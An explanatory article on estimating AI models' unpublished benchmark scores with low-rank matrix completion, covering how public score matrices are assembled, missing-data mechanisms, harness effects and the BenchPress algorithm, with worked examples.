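# Predicting undisclosed AI evaluation results from public benchmark scores by matrix completion

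## What an undisclosed result is and why other scores can predict it

Matrix completion is a family of statistical methods that estimate the empty cells of a table from the filled ones. It is familiar from recommender systems, which predict customers' missing ratings from the ratings they have given. Researchers now apply the same methods to AI evaluations, also called benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. Developers publish a new model's scores on some evaluations and not on others. Models that do well on one evaluation tend to do well on many, so the published scores give some indication of the missing ones.

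For example, OpenAI released its flagship model GPT-6 Astra in September 2026. The launch post, *GPT-6 Astra*, has forty rows of scores for Astra, its predecessor GPT-5.6 Sol, three of Anthropic's Claude models and one of Google's Gemini models. Sol's score is missing from only two rows. One is Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), a set of 2,500 questions in dozens of subjects, hard even for specialists, in the version where the model may use tools such as web search. Here are the HLE scores beside those for four other tests from the same post: graduate-level science questions (GPQA Diamond), hard-to-find facts on the web (BrowseComp), research mathematics (FrontierMath Tier 4) and abstract puzzles (ARC-AGI-2).

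| Model | GPQA Diamond | BrowseComp | FrontierMath Tier 4 | ARC-AGI-2 | HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.0 | 91.5 | 97.6 | 95.0 | 57.2 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 94.6 | 90.4 | 83.0 | 92.5 | – |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 93.7 | – | 87.8 | 90.0 | 65.0 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 92.6 | 87.4 | 87.8 | 89.2 | 63.8 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 93.7 | 90.8 | 73.2 | 90.4 | 63.6 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 95.3 | – | – | – | – |

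The other obvious sources don't have the number either. OpenAI's July launch post for Sol, *GPT‑5.6* (2026), has no HLE row (its "Agents' Last Exam" is a different test). Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 takes competitors' figures from their developers' documents and from leaderboards, but it has a dash for Sol on HLE both with and without tools.

A sensible guess for Sol's missing HLE score is somewhere in the fifties. Astra did better than Sol on all 38 rows where both have a result, which suggests that Sol would score at or below Astra's 57.2. Sol also beats all three Claude models on GPQA Diamond and ARC-AGI-2, so a ranking by general strength would put it above 65 on HLE. But Astra beats the Claude models by more on those two evaluations and still trails them by at least six points on HLE, so something about this exam, or about how the two companies ran it, favours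 the Claude models. The guess has no margin of error and rests on a single OpenAI model. Matrix completion does this kind of reasoning systematically, over many more models and evaluations.

### The score matrix and low rank

A score matrix is a table with one row per AI model and one column per evaluation, where each filled cell holds one score. An undisclosed result is a cell with no public score, either because nobody ran the evaluation or because somebody ran it and did not publish the score. Six of the thirty cells in the table above are empty, and full-size matrices are much emptier. *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval* (Zeng and Papailiopoulos, 2026) gathered public scores for 188 models on 316 evaluations, which filled 7.6% of the cells. Merging near-duplicates and dropping the sparsest rows and columns left 84 models and 133 evaluations, with 23.3% of the cells filled.

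Undisclosed scores can be estimated because such matrices seem to have low rank, meaning that a few numbers per model and a few per evaluation reproduce most of the table. The model's numbers are called factor values, and the evaluation's are called loadings. The estimated score is the sum of each factor value times its matching loading.

Suppose scores depend on two factors, and evaluations A, B and C have loadings of (8, 1), (5, 4) and (6, 2). A new model has published scores of 75 on A and 57 on B, but none on C. Only the factor values 9 and 3 give both published scores (9×8 + 3×1 = 75 and 9×5 + 3×4 = 57). The same values give an estimate of 9×6 + 3×2 = 60 on C. Real scores are noisy and the loadings aren't known in advance, so the actual methods fit factor values and loadings to all the filled cells as closely as possible.

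People name the factors after the fit by looking at the numbers, and call the first one "general capability" or something similar. In the HLE example, one factor might track overall strength, and a second might track whatever sets the Claude models apart from OpenAI's. If HLE has a sizeable loading on the second factor, the estimate for Sol will be close to Astra's score and far from the Claude scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos found that two factors described most of the variation in their matrix of 133 evaluations.

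If an evaluation measures a skill that no other column measures, the other columns cannot help predict its scores. Running a predictable evaluation is still useful because, as Zeng and Papailiopoulos note, it can show where a model fails or whether the model has seen the test data before.

### Four ways for a cell to be empty

Most empty cells are probably evaluations that nobody ran, since nobody has much reason to run all 316 tests on all 188 models. Anthropic, for example, writes that it may omit costly work for models that do not push the frontier, because the results would be unlikely to change its risk assessment. This work includes uplift trials, which measure how much a model helps people with a dangerous task. An estimate for an evaluation that nobody ran is a forecast of the score the model would get if someone ran it.

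Other cells are empty because someone ran the evaluation and withheld the result. Developers constantly test a model while building it, to compare checkpoints and variants, and publish only a small fraction of the scores. Outside testers do not always control publication either. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI models can do, evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal team had to approve the post before publication. METR did publish, but similar terms can keep a third party's results private. The true score for a withheld cell already exists, so someone with access to it could check the estimate today.

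A cell can also be empty because the published score comes from a different protocol (the rules for running the test). Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 5 scores 56.3 on HLE without tools and 64.7 with them. Zoom's *Humanity's Last Exam Leaderboard for Agents with Tools* criticizes other leaderboards for often mixing scores on the full exam with scores on its text-only part. Scores with the same label can also differ between sources. For Opus 5 with tools, OpenAI's table lists 63.6, while Anthropic's lists 64.7. Anthropic's figure depends on a cap of one million tokens, a list of blocked websites that discuss the exam, an AI grader and a second AI that looks for copied answers. Another tester could make any of these choices differently.

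Protocols can affect scores far more than that. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, OpenAI's table lists 99.9% for Astra and 7.8% for Sol. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra's score came with a harness (the software that connects a model to a test) that preserves the model's reasoning between requests and compacts long conversations. OpenAI's footnote mentions a special harness only for Astra, and Sol's score matches the figure OpenAI had already published in July, so the two scores are apparently not comparable. OpenAI reports the size of the effect in *How two settings tripled our ARC-AGI-3 scores*. In its preview system card for GPT-5.6, OpenAI plotted curves over different amounts of reasoning instead of giving single scores, so whoever builds the matrix has to pick a point on the curve. An estimate from a table that mixes protocols reflects that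 mixture. Zeng and Papailiopoulos say their own method predicts what the public record would extrapolate to, and that a controlled re-run might give a different result.

The last kind of gap is a result that has not been published yet. The same preview card said an updated version would follow at general release. *Claude Opus 5 vs GPT-5.6 Sol*, a comparison page from Artificial Analysis, which runs its own tests, labels such values as estimates with independent evaluation forthcoming. These cells are useful to anyone who makes predictions, because they can check them against the published results without running the tests themselves.

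Artificial Analysis very probably has an HLE score for Sol under its own protocol, because it gives Sol 47 points on an index that includes HLE among its ten evaluations. That score could not go directly into OpenAI's column, because the two sources can differ. Artificial Analysis' *Humanity's Last Exam Benchmark* lists Claude Fable 5.1 at 59.1, six points below the figure in OpenAI's row. Outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI ever ran the exam on Sol with tools. Sol's blank may well be permanent, because Artificial Analysis' *GPT-5.6 Sol* already lists the model as deprecated in favour of the newer GPT-6 Sol, and few people will go back to test it.

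### Missing at random and not at random

Statisticians sort missing scores into three categories according to what their absence depends on, not how each score came to be missing. The categories have rather confusing names.

Scores are missing completely at random when the chance that a score is missing doesn't depend on the model, the evaluation or the score itself. This happens when a researcher runs every test and then hides some results at random. Zhao, Xu and colleagues (2025) worked in roughly this setting in *Can We Predict Performance of Large Models across Vision-Language Tasks?*. They evaluated 108 models that handle both images and text on 176 datasets, hid some of the results and tried to predict them from the rest. They wanted to reduce computing costs, and no developer controlled which scores they could see.

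Data are missing at random when their absence depends only on observable information. Suppose nobody runs a 2026 evaluation on models from 2024. The missing scores would be low on average, since older models are weaker. But the table includes release dates and the older models' other scores, and once an estimate accounts for these, a score's absence gives no further information about its value. Much of the public record may be like this. Zeng and Papailiopoulos find that popular models on popular evaluations are over-represented, and popularity is observable.

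Data are "missing not at random" when the chance that a score is missing depends on its value, even after accounting for everything observable. For example, a developer might run ten evaluations and publish only the seven on which its model beats a rival. Two models with identical published scores can then differ in their hidden ones, and a missing score is a hint that the result was bad.

A developer can leave out results that would have been low without acting in bad faith. According to a footnote in OpenAI's Astra post, Claude Fable 5 and 5.1 are absent from three biology and chemistry evaluations because they refuse most of the questions. If refusals count as wrong answers, their scores would have been very low, and estimates based on their other scores would be much too high. Those estimates might still be fair for what the models could do without their safeguards, so anyone filling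 in the missing scores has to decide which of the two they want to estimate. For two other evaluations, OpenAI avoided the problem by using the scores of Mythos, which it describes as Fable with fewer safeguards.

Withholding a result does not necessarily make it missing not at random. A company that keeps all its security test results confidential, good and bad, is selecting by topic rather than by score. A result can also be missing not at random when the test was never run, if the developer skipped it because it expected a low score. The published scores alone cannot show whether the others are missing at random or not at random, because telling the two apart would require the missing scores. The only clue in Sol's case is weak evidence that OpenAI does not hide every poor result on this exam, since it published Astra's 57.2, the lowest score in its row.

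### Who wants the estimates, and the alternative of sampling questions

Forecasters want series without gaps. Someone who tracks OpenAI's flagship models on HLE with tools is missing a score for July 2026, and an estimate with a realistic margin of error is better than a straight line between the scores on either side. Errors in individual estimates matter less to forecasters, as long as they average out over many models.

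Outside evaluators have limited time with a model, so Zhao and colleagues propose that they first run the tests whose estimated scores are most uncertain. A measured score far from its estimate is also worth checking, since the model may have seen the test in training or the tester may have set it up badly. Zeng and Papailiopoulos report that evaluations can cost thousands of dollars and take several days, so a company choosing which model to buy could make a shortlist from estimated scores and run its own tests on two or three finalists.

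Regulators are in the hardest position, because they would usually care about one particular cell. If a developer publishes nothing on a hazardous capability, an estimate close to a legal or voluntary threshold is a good reason to ask for the result, but poor evidence that the model crossed the threshold.

If a model is open to the public, running part of the evaluation is a more direct way to estimate its score. Researchers in a separate line of work select a small set of questions from one benchmark and estimate the full score from the model's answers. For HLE, ordinary sampling arithmetic puts the margin of error at about six points either way for a score near 57 and 250 randomly drawn questions, and more questions would narrow it. Matrix completion has no such guarantee, and more computing time does not provide one. However, it can produce an estimate without access to the model or the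 questions, which are usually unavailable when the test is private, the model has been retired or the developer never released the system. Zhao and colleagues regard the two approaches as complementary, since a score estimated from a sample of questions can go into the matrix and help to predict other cells.

How useful matrix completion is for predicting an undisclosed result depends on how accurate its estimates are when someone can check them, and on how those estimates are affected when developers choose which scores to publish partly because the scores are good.

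## Assembling the score matrix from public reports

Nobody publishes a complete table of AI evaluation scores, so anyone who wants to predict the missing scores has to collect the published ones first. Zeng and Papailiopoulos describe how they did this in enough detail for others to follow, and most of the choices they faced would come up for anyone doing the same.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos started with GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a few other recent models. For each one they collected scores from the release post, the system card, the technical report and the model card on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models and datasets. Developers usually report a few competitors' scores beside their own. Whenever the pair found a model that was not on their list, they added it and went through its documents too, until a full round turned up no new models. Then they searched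 six leaderboards, including those of ARC Prize, LMArena and Epoch AI (a research organisation that tracks AI progress), for scores the developers had not reported. By May 2026 they had 4,493 scores, which filled 7.6% of the 188 × 316 matrix.

This procedure finds models mainly through comparison tables, so it favours those that developers consider worth comparing with. A model that no competitor mentions enters the matrix only if someone thinks of it at the start or it appears on a leaderboard. The same is true of an evaluation that only academics run.

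### Choosing one score for each cell

Many cells had several candidate scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos used the value from the release post if there was one, and otherwise from the system card, the technical report, the Hugging Face model card or a leaderboard, in that order. They broke ties by taking the most recent value. In their example record, GPT-5.2 has 100.0 on AIME 2025, a 30-question mathematics competition, from OpenAI's release post. They list the 99.0 from a model card only as an alternative.

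They acknowledge that developers' own scores may be too optimistic compared with independent ones. Because the matrix uses release posts first and leaderboards last, any such optimism enters the matrix, and the estimates will be closer to what a developer would announce than to what an outside tester would find. That suits a forecaster who wants to predict the next announcement, but not a regulator. The choice is at least partly reversible because the August 2026 version of the data has 2,756 alternative scores alongside the 8,713 primary ones. A user could put the leaderboards first and see how much the estimates change.

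The published order of sources ranks types of document but does not specify which developer's document to use. Following it literally would mean taking Claude Opus 5's score on HLE with tools from OpenAI's launch post for GPT-6 Astra rather than from Anthropic's own system card. The two figures are only about a point apart, but a collector should decide in advance how to handle such cases.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos also used one setting per model, typically the one the developer emphasises. For GPT-5.2, that is the "xhigh" level of reasoning effort. An estimate for such a model therefore describes it at an expensive setting that many of its users will never choose. *Balance of Benchmarks* (Lin and Lin, 2026) keeps different settings separate instead. Its matrix of developer-reported scores, WildScores, has 354 model configurations and 148 evaluations, with scores in 10.3% of the cells.

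Evaluation settings can also vary within a column. Microsoft's *benchpress score matrix*, the released data behind Zeng and Papailiopoulos's work, has a preferred setting for each evaluation and notes on what to do when nobody reports it. For HumanEval, a set of short programming problems, the curators prefer scores obtained without tools, but they accept a score with tools if there is no other and flag the mismatch. SWE-bench Multimodal, a test of fixing software using images, has no standard harness, so they accept any harness that a lab has published.

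### Near-duplicate rows and columns

Suppose a matrix has one row for a model at high reasoning effort and another for the same model at medium effort. If a researcher hides a medium-effort score to test the method, the method can predict it closely from the high-effort row. With enough such pairs, the average error looks small. But a newly released model has no closely matching row in the matrix, so the method will do worse on new models, which are the cases people care about.

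Columns can cause the same problem. LongFact-Concepts and LongFact-Objects measure how often a model makes false claims in long answers, and Zeng and Papailiopoulos found a correlation of 0.997 between them. A straight-line fit from one to the other had a median error of less than 0.4 points. But a developer who leaves out one of these results will probably leave out the other, so one score is rarely available when the other needs to be predicted.

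Duplicate columns also change the model rankings derived from the matrix. When Lin and Lin added complete copies of existing columns to WildScores, models moved by an average of 1.95 places under a method that weights every column equally. The average shift fell to 0.63 places when they gave less weight to evaluations with similar descriptions.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos kept one row per model and aimed for one column per family of evaluations. If a model had no score on the chosen version, they sometimes filled the cell with its score on another version that used the same scale. The resulting matrix has 181 models, 304 evaluations and 4,177 scores. The merging was incomplete, and the final list still has three columns for HLE (without tools, with tools, and text-only). The text-only version contains 2,158 of the exam's 2,500 questions, so a model's hidden HLE score is easy to predict when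 its text-only score is visible.

Some of these columns may be worth keeping, since tools can make a real difference to a score. It may be better to keep the related columns but hide all of them together when testing. Lin and Lin do this with families of evaluations that share questions or derive from one another.

New versions of an evaluation raise a similar problem. Epoch AI puts the error rate in the original FrontierMath at 43% for the three easier tiers and 40% for Tier 4, and has released a corrected version. If a model has scores on both, Epoch uses only the corrected one in its capability index. It rescales the old scores so that the highest score possible on the faulty version counts as 100%. Copying both sets of scores into one column without adjustment would show an increase in ability that came partly from correcting the test.

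### What the filter gives up

Even after merging, most rows and columns were nearly empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos therefore kept only models with at least 15 scores and evaluations with at least eight. Dropping an evaluation can push a model below 15, and dropping that model can push another evaluation below eight, so they repeated the filter until it removed nothing more. That left 2,604 scores in the 84 × 133 matrix they used for their main results.

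They also tried other thresholds. For each one they hid some of every model's scores, predicted them with the same low-rank method and took the median absolute error, the middle value of the absolute differences between predicted and true scores. Here are most of the results:

| Minimum scores per model | Minimum scores per evaluation | Models × evaluations | Scores | Cells filled | Median absolute error (points) |
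|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 181 × 304 | 4,177 | 7.6% | 4.92 |
| 10 | 16 | 112 × 70 | 2,246 | 28.6% | 4.79 |
| **15** | **8** | **84 × 133** | **2,604** | **23.3%** | **4.63** |
| 20 | 8 | 49 × 110 | 1,885 | 35.0% | 4.05 |
| 15 | 12 | 61 × 81 | 1,811 | 36.7% | 3.92 |
| 20 | 12 | 41 × 69 | 1,353 | 47.8% | 3.91 |
| 15 | 16 | 53 × 53 | 1,337 | 47.6% | 3.83 |

The errors range from 3.83 to 4.92 points, and the chosen threshold's error is in the upper half of that range. This is some evidence that Zeng and Papailiopoulos did not pick the threshold to make their method look better. They describe it as a practical balance and consider other choices equally reasonable.

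Each error in the table is measured only on the scores that passed that filter. Strict filters keep the scores of much-tested models on popular evaluations, which are easier to predict, so the lower errors at the bottom of the table do not show that a strict filter improves predictions of the same scores. A strict filter also leaves fewer missing scores to estimate. The 53 × 53 matrix has 1,472 empty cells, compared with 8,568 in the chosen matrix. With thresholds of 20 and 16, no matrix remains.

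Filtering out evaluations with few published scores often removes the ones whose missing scores are most interesting. If only five developers have published a score on a test of dangerous capabilities, a threshold of eight removes that test, and nobody can use the matrix to estimate a sixth developer's score. Lowering the threshold would restore the test but leave very little data for the estimate. Even in the filtered matrix, the correlation of 0.99 between GDPval (a test of professional work) and WideSearch (a test of web search) rests on only five models. Zeng and Papailiopoulos warn that it reflects the strength of those models and not a real relationship between the tests.

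Collecting more data doesn't necessarily make the matrix denser. The update of 26 August 2026 covers 283 models and 712 evaluations before filtering. The average model has about 31 scores, up from 24, but the average evaluation has 12, down from 14, because new evaluations are released faster than developers run them. Filtering with the same thresholds leaves 129 models and 253 evaluations, with 4,905 scores filling 15.0% of the cells.

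### Where the scores come from

Zeng and Papailiopoulos give different accounts of who published the scores. When describing the collection, they write that roughly half of the values come from a source outside the model's own provider. In the caption to a chart of the final matrix, they write that roughly four in five come from the provider's own materials, which would leave only one in five from outside sources.

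It is unlikely that the figures differ because the first covers the full collection and the second covers only the filtered matrix. If that were the reason, about nine in ten of the dropped scores would have to come from outside sources. But many of the evaluations that Microsoft marks as excluded from the final matrix come from developers' own documents, such as OpenAI's internal Expert-SWE test and several that ByteDance reported in a model card.

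It seems more likely that the two figures differ in whether they include scores that developers published for competitors' models. When OpenAI publishes a score for a Claude model, for example, the source is a model developer, but not the developer of that model. If the four in five includes such scores and the half excludes them, both figures can be right, and about 30% of the matrix consists of such scores. This is a guess, but the released format has a web address for every score and a provider for every model, so matching the two would settle the question.

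Who reported each score matters because a developer has different reasons for publishing its own results than for publishing its competitors'. If four in five scores are developers' reports on their own models, the matrix depends heavily on what each company chose to announce.

### When the harness matters more than the model

On 3 September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, each with a different harness. Astra scored 62.7% with the Standard harness, which ARC Prize treats as the like-for-like comparison, and 99.9% with the Provider Adapter, which helps the model manage long conversations. OpenAI lists the 99.9% score.

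The harness changed Astra's ARC-AGI-3 score by 37 points. By comparison, the leading models in OpenAI's launch table differ by at most 8 points on GPQA Diamond, BrowseComp, ARC-AGI-2 and HLE with tools, and by 24 on FrontierMath Tier 4. OpenAI lists GPT-5.6 Sol at 7.8% on ARC-AGI-3, so Astra leads it by either 92 or 55 points, depending on which of Astra's two scores goes into the matrix. A rule that puts release posts first would select the 99.9%, and a method that fits factor values to the matrix would then treat the harness's effect as part of Astra's ability.

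Older and simpler tests have the same problem on a smaller scale. *Every Eval Ever* (Batzner, Nelaturu and colleagues, 2026) cites scores of 63.7 and 48.8 for LLaMA 65B, an early Meta model, on the multiple-choice test MMLU. The scores differ because they were produced with different evaluation harnesses.

A harness's effect on scores can depend on the model, so adding or subtracting a fixed number of points for each harness may not correct for it. Batzner and colleagues compared two harnesses on CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing published research, using Claude Opus 4.1 and Opus 4.5. Switching harnesses raised one model's accuracy substantially and lowered the other's.

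Zeng and Papailiopoulos accept a mixture of settings because requiring a single one would leave too few scores, and because they want to know roughly where a model would land, not its exact score. They note that repeated runs of the same test can differ by 1 to 3 points, and that changing the harness can shift a score by more than 5. Some of the 4.63-point error is therefore probably noise in the published scores, which a better prediction method would not remove. As a more cautious check, Lin and Lin identified 38 columns with conflicting protocols and repeated one of their tests without them.

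### Ready-made collections

A researcher who doesn't want to crawl release posts can start from an existing collection such as HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models), a leaderboard whose operators run the models themselves. Zeng and Papailiopoulos rebuilt a matrix from it with 83 models, 207 evaluations and 9,776 scores. About 57% of the cells have a score, far more than in any matrix built from developers' reports. HELM also avoids much of the selective reporting in those reports, because its operators decide what to publish. But it has no columns for the tests that developers run only in-house, which are often the ones with undisclosed results.

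Scores can be inconsistent even when every evaluation is run in the same framework. Batzner and colleagues reran 14 HELM evaluations on three models and compared the answers one by one. On one evaluation, the rerun drew different examples from the same dataset because the order of the rows had changed. On another, Pythia, an open model, had scored zero because HELM's official records contained empty answers from it. The local copy of Pythia produced answers, some of them correct.

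Every Eval Ever is much larger. Batzner and colleagues built it as a shared format and public database for results from any source, including leaderboards, papers and evaluation software logs. In May 2026 it had more than 200,000 results for 22,235 models on 2,273 evaluations, covering less than half a percent of the possible combinations. After applying their usual thresholds, Zeng and Papailiopoulos got a matrix of 653 models and 498 evaluations, with 24,879 scores that filled about 8% of the cells.

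The format records where a result came from separately from who ran the test, which can be the model's developer, an independent party or the person submitting the record. Every run gets its own identifier, so both LLaMA scores stay in the database and users decide which to use. But contributors can only submit what the original source disclosed. The service or platform that ran the model is unknown in 98% of the rows. On average across the 31 reporting formats in the database, only 23% of records include the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

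*Submodular Benchmark Selection* (Smola, 2026) pooled nine leaderboards by matching model names, which gave a matrix of 118 models and 114 evaluations with 31.2% of the cells filled. But scores listed under the same model name may come from different settings. The same result can also appear in more than one collection, so two matching scores are not always independent measurements. For example, the EvalEval Coalition's *Cross-post Every Eval Ever results to Hugging Face* explains how to post the same results in both places.

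### What to record for each cell

A collector should record at least the source, the date, the setting and who ran the test, because the score alone is not enough to sort out any of these problems later. The source and the tester need separate fields, because a company that prints a competitor's score may have run the test itself or copied the number. Hugging Face's *Hub documentation* lists another useful field, which shows whether anyone has independently verified the result. The date matters because evaluations can change while keeping the same name. For example, Microsoft notes that the retail part of τ²-bench, a test of customer-service agents, went from 115 tasks to 114 after corrections.

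Collectors should also record why a cell is empty. Zeng and Papailiopoulos's format and Every Eval Ever both have one record per result, so neither has an obvious place for this. A collector can keep a separate list instead. Sometimes the reason is public, as with the Claude models' refusals on biology and chemistry questions. When it is not, the collector should enter "unknown" and list the places they searched.

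| Field | GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3 | GPT-5.6 Sol on HLE with tools |
|---|---|---|
| Score | 62.7 | none |
| Other scores found | 99.9 (Provider Adapter harness) | none |
| Source | ARC Prize's results page | no figure in OpenAI's launch posts for Sol and Astra or in Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 |
| Date | 3 September 2026 | latest source checked: September 2026 |
| Setting | Standard harness | not applicable |
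| Who ran it | ARC Prize | unknown whether OpenAI did |
| Reason for the gap | not applicable | unknown |

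## Estimating scattered missing scores with a low-rank model

A low-rank model can fill the gaps in a score matrix only if the published scores depend on a few shared factors. Zeng and Papailiopoulos review earlier work that found signs of this in smaller tables, before anyone tried it on current frontier models. *Revealing the structure of language model capabilities* (Burnell et al., 2023) described the scores of 29 models on 27 HELM tasks with three factors: reasoning, comprehension and core language modelling. *Evidence of interrelated cognitive-like capabilities in large language models* (Ilić and Gignac, 2024) found that one factor explained 85% of the variance in scores between 591 models on 12 evaluations. *Benchmark scores = general capability + claudiness* (2025), by Greg Burnham of Epoch AI, separated a general capability from a remainder that depended on the developer.

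Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto used the idea for prediction in *Observational scaling laws and the predictability of language model performance* (2024). They summarised each model with a few capability values, computed from a fixed set of standard evaluations, and then fitted a separate regression from those values to each ability they wanted to predict. This suits tables in which nearly every model has scores on the standard evaluations, and theirs had less than 5% of the entries missing. Public matrices of frontier models have far more gaps. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried the method on their own matrix, they first had to fill in the missing scores for the eight most common evaluations. The median error was 5.94 points, compared with 4.63 for their own method. They still consider the older method better for predicting a strong model's scores when the table contains only weaker models.

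### How many factors the data can support

Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, arrived at eight factors, though they don't claim that eight is the only correct number. They evaluated 60 models on 44 tasks, averaged the scores over three prompts per task, and used factor analysis, which separates variation that several tasks share from variation specific to one task. They used two conventional rules to decide how many factors to keep. Each factor had to explain more variance than a single task contributes, and the factors together had to explain 85% of the total. They gave the factors names such as "long-document comprehension" and "graduate-level reasoning". Tasks that look alike sometimes ended up on different factors. For example, GPQA and TriviaQA are both question-answering tasks, but GPQA was grouped with graduate-level reasoning and TriviaQA with long-document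 comprehension.

Zeng and Papailiopoulos asked instead how many factors predict hidden scores best. They hid some of the published scores, estimated them with different numbers of factors and compared the errors. The error was lowest with two factors and rose when they added more. To check that the method wasn't just copying scores from a model's close relatives, they removed the newest 17 models from the matrix and predicted the rest of each one's scores from the older models and two thirds of its own. Two factors were still best with logits, but one, two and three factors did about equally well with raw scores.

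The estimates of eight factors and two factors are compatible, because each extra factor adds one number to estimate for every model and every evaluation. Eight factors would require estimating 1,736 numbers for the 84 × 133 matrix, which has only 2,604 scores. In the 60 × 44 table of Maimon and colleagues, they require 832 numbers for 2,640 cells. The public scores may well depend on more than two real factors, with too little data to estimate the others. The two-factor result indicates how complex a statistical model the public scores can support, but it is weak evidence of how many distinct abilities AI systems have.

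Zeng and Papailiopoulos also looked at blocks of their matrix with no empty cells and calculated how much of the variance one and two factors explain:

| Evaluations | Models | Variance explained by one factor | Variance explained by two factors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 42 | 90.4% | 97.6% |
| 7 | 11 | 78.2% | 91.2% |
| 10 | 7 | 86.5% | 95.0% |
| 13 | 6 | 89.6% | 95.9% |

Two factors explain more than 90% of the variance in every block, but the blocks are very small. A block with four evaluations can have at most four factors, and one with six models can have at most five once the averages are subtracted, so two factors would explain much of the variance even in random numbers. The blocks also consist of models and evaluations that developers report unusually often. The test on hidden scores is better evidence for using two factors because it draws on the whole matrix and measures how well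 missing scores can be predicted.

### What the two factors seem to mean

To interpret the factors, Zeng and Papailiopoulos filled in the whole matrix and looked at which models and evaluations were at the extremes. The stronger factor looks like general capability. GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro are at the top, and small or old models such as Llama 3.2 1B and GPT-3.5 Turbo are at the bottom. All 133 evaluations have loadings of the same sign and roughly similar size. Filling in the gaps could have created some of this uniformity, so they also checked the published scores alone and found that 131 of the 133 evaluations correlated positively with the factor.

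The weaker factor separates evaluations by domain, with coding and long documents on one side and web search and competition mathematics on the other. It doesn't rank models by strength, since Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Claude 3.7 Sonnet are above GPT-5.5 on it. Zeng and Papailiopoulos cite work by Zhang and colleagues that links this factor to how much a developer trained a model on the kind of task being evaluated. Four of the five models at the coding end are Claude models, which fits Burnham's developer-specific remainder. Age may also matter, because two of the evaluations at the other end are mathematics contests from 2026, and few older models are likely to have scores on them.

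The factors' names don't affect the estimates, so someone who disagrees with the label "general capability" can still use them. As Maimon and colleagues point out, the loadings are fixed only up to a rotation, so the factors can be mixed into new ones that reproduce exactly the same scores.

### The BenchPress algorithm

Zeng and Papailiopoulos's method, BenchPress, first converts each percentage score s to its logit, log(s/(100 − s)), using the natural logarithm. A score of 50 becomes 0, 73.1 becomes 1 and 88.1 becomes 2. One logit corresponds to fewer points as scores approach 100, which helps on tests where strong models score close together near the top. Scores of exactly 0 or 100 would have infinite logits, so BenchPress moves them slightly inwards before converting them. How exceptional GPT-5.2's 100.0 on AIME 2025 looks therefore depends partly on the size of this adjustment. BenchPress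 leaves scores that aren't percentages, such as ratings on the programming site Codeforces, unchanged.

BenchPress then standardises each column by subtracting the average of its filled cells and dividing by their standard deviation, so a value of 1 means one standard deviation above the average on any evaluation. Without this step, evaluations with widely spread scores would influence the fit more than those with tightly packed scores.

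The main step is to choose factor values and loadings that make the following quantity as small as possible:

∑ (x − g − a − c − u₁v₁ − u₂v₂)² + 0.1 × (∑u² + ∑v²)

The sum on the left runs over all filled cells, and x is the standardised score in a cell. The average of all filled cells is g. The model's offset, a, is the model's average minus g, and the evaluation's offset, c, is the evaluation's average minus g. Subtracting g, a and c from x leaves a residual, which shows whether the model does better or worse on this evaluation than its general level suggests. BenchPress approximates the residual with two factors, where u₁ and u₂ are the model's factor values and v₁ and v₂ are the evaluation's loadings.

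The term on the right penalizes large factor values and loadings. Without it, a model with only two or three published scores could get extreme factor values that reproduce those scores perfectly but give absurd estimates for its missing scores. Zeng and Papailiopoulos tried penalties of 0.01, 0.1 and 1, and chose 0.1.

Standardising makes every column average zero, so g and c are zero too. BenchPress restores each evaluation's difficulty only at the end, when it reverses the standardisation. It therefore describes each model with three numbers: an offset and two factor values. The test that favoured two factors used a method without a separate offset, so it doesn't show directly that two is the best number for BenchPress. The offset probably captures much of the same variation as the general-capability factor, whose loadings are all fairly similar.

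Finding the factor values and loadings together is hard because both are unknown and the formula multiplies them. Alternating least squares solves for one set at a time. It starts with random loadings and holds them fixed while it finds each model's factor values. It does this by regressing the model's residuals on the loadings of the evaluations the model has taken, with the penalty added, which has an exact solution. It then fixes the factor values and finds each evaluation's loadings in the same way, from the residuals of the models that have taken it. No step can increase the total, so the values settle as these steps repeat. Different random starts can lead to different solutions, so BenchPress averages the results of ten runs.

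Finally, BenchPress multiplies each estimate by the column's standard deviation, adds the column's average and converts the logit back to a percentage.

### A worked example

Suppose three models have scores on evaluations A, B and C, and a fourth has scores only on A and B. The logits are in brackets:

| Model | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50.0 (0) | 26.9 (−1) | 11.9 (−2) |
| 2 | 73.1 (1) | 50.0 (0) | 26.9 (−1) |
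| 3 | 88.1 (2) | 73.1 (1) | 50.0 (0) |
| 4 | 81.8 (1.5) | 62.2 (0.5) | ? |

The first three models have average logits of 1 on A, 0 on B and −1 on C. The fourth model is 0.5 above those averages on both A and B, so a sensible estimate for C is −1 + 0.5 = −0.5. Converting this logit back to a score gives 100/(1 + e^0.5), or 37.8.

The same calculation in raw points gives a different answer. The average scores are 70.4 on A, 50.0 on B and 29.6 on C. The fourth model is 11.4 points above average on A and 12.2 on B, so adding the mean of these, 11.8, to the average on C gives an estimate of 41.4. This assumes that a better model gains the same number of points on every evaluation, but model 2 beats model 1 by 23 points on A and B and by only 15 on C. The example can't prove that logits are better, because its numbers were chosen to line up in logits. On the real matrix, Zeng and Papailiopoulos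 measured a modest advantage, with a median error of 7.77% of the true score using logits and 8.25% using untransformed scores.

BenchPress would start with a slightly lower estimate for the fourth model on C, about 36 from the model's offset alone. It takes plain averages of whichever cells are filled, so this strong model raises the averages for A and B but not for C. Its offset from those averages therefore understates how far it exceeds the other models. The difference is small here, but selective publication can make it larger.

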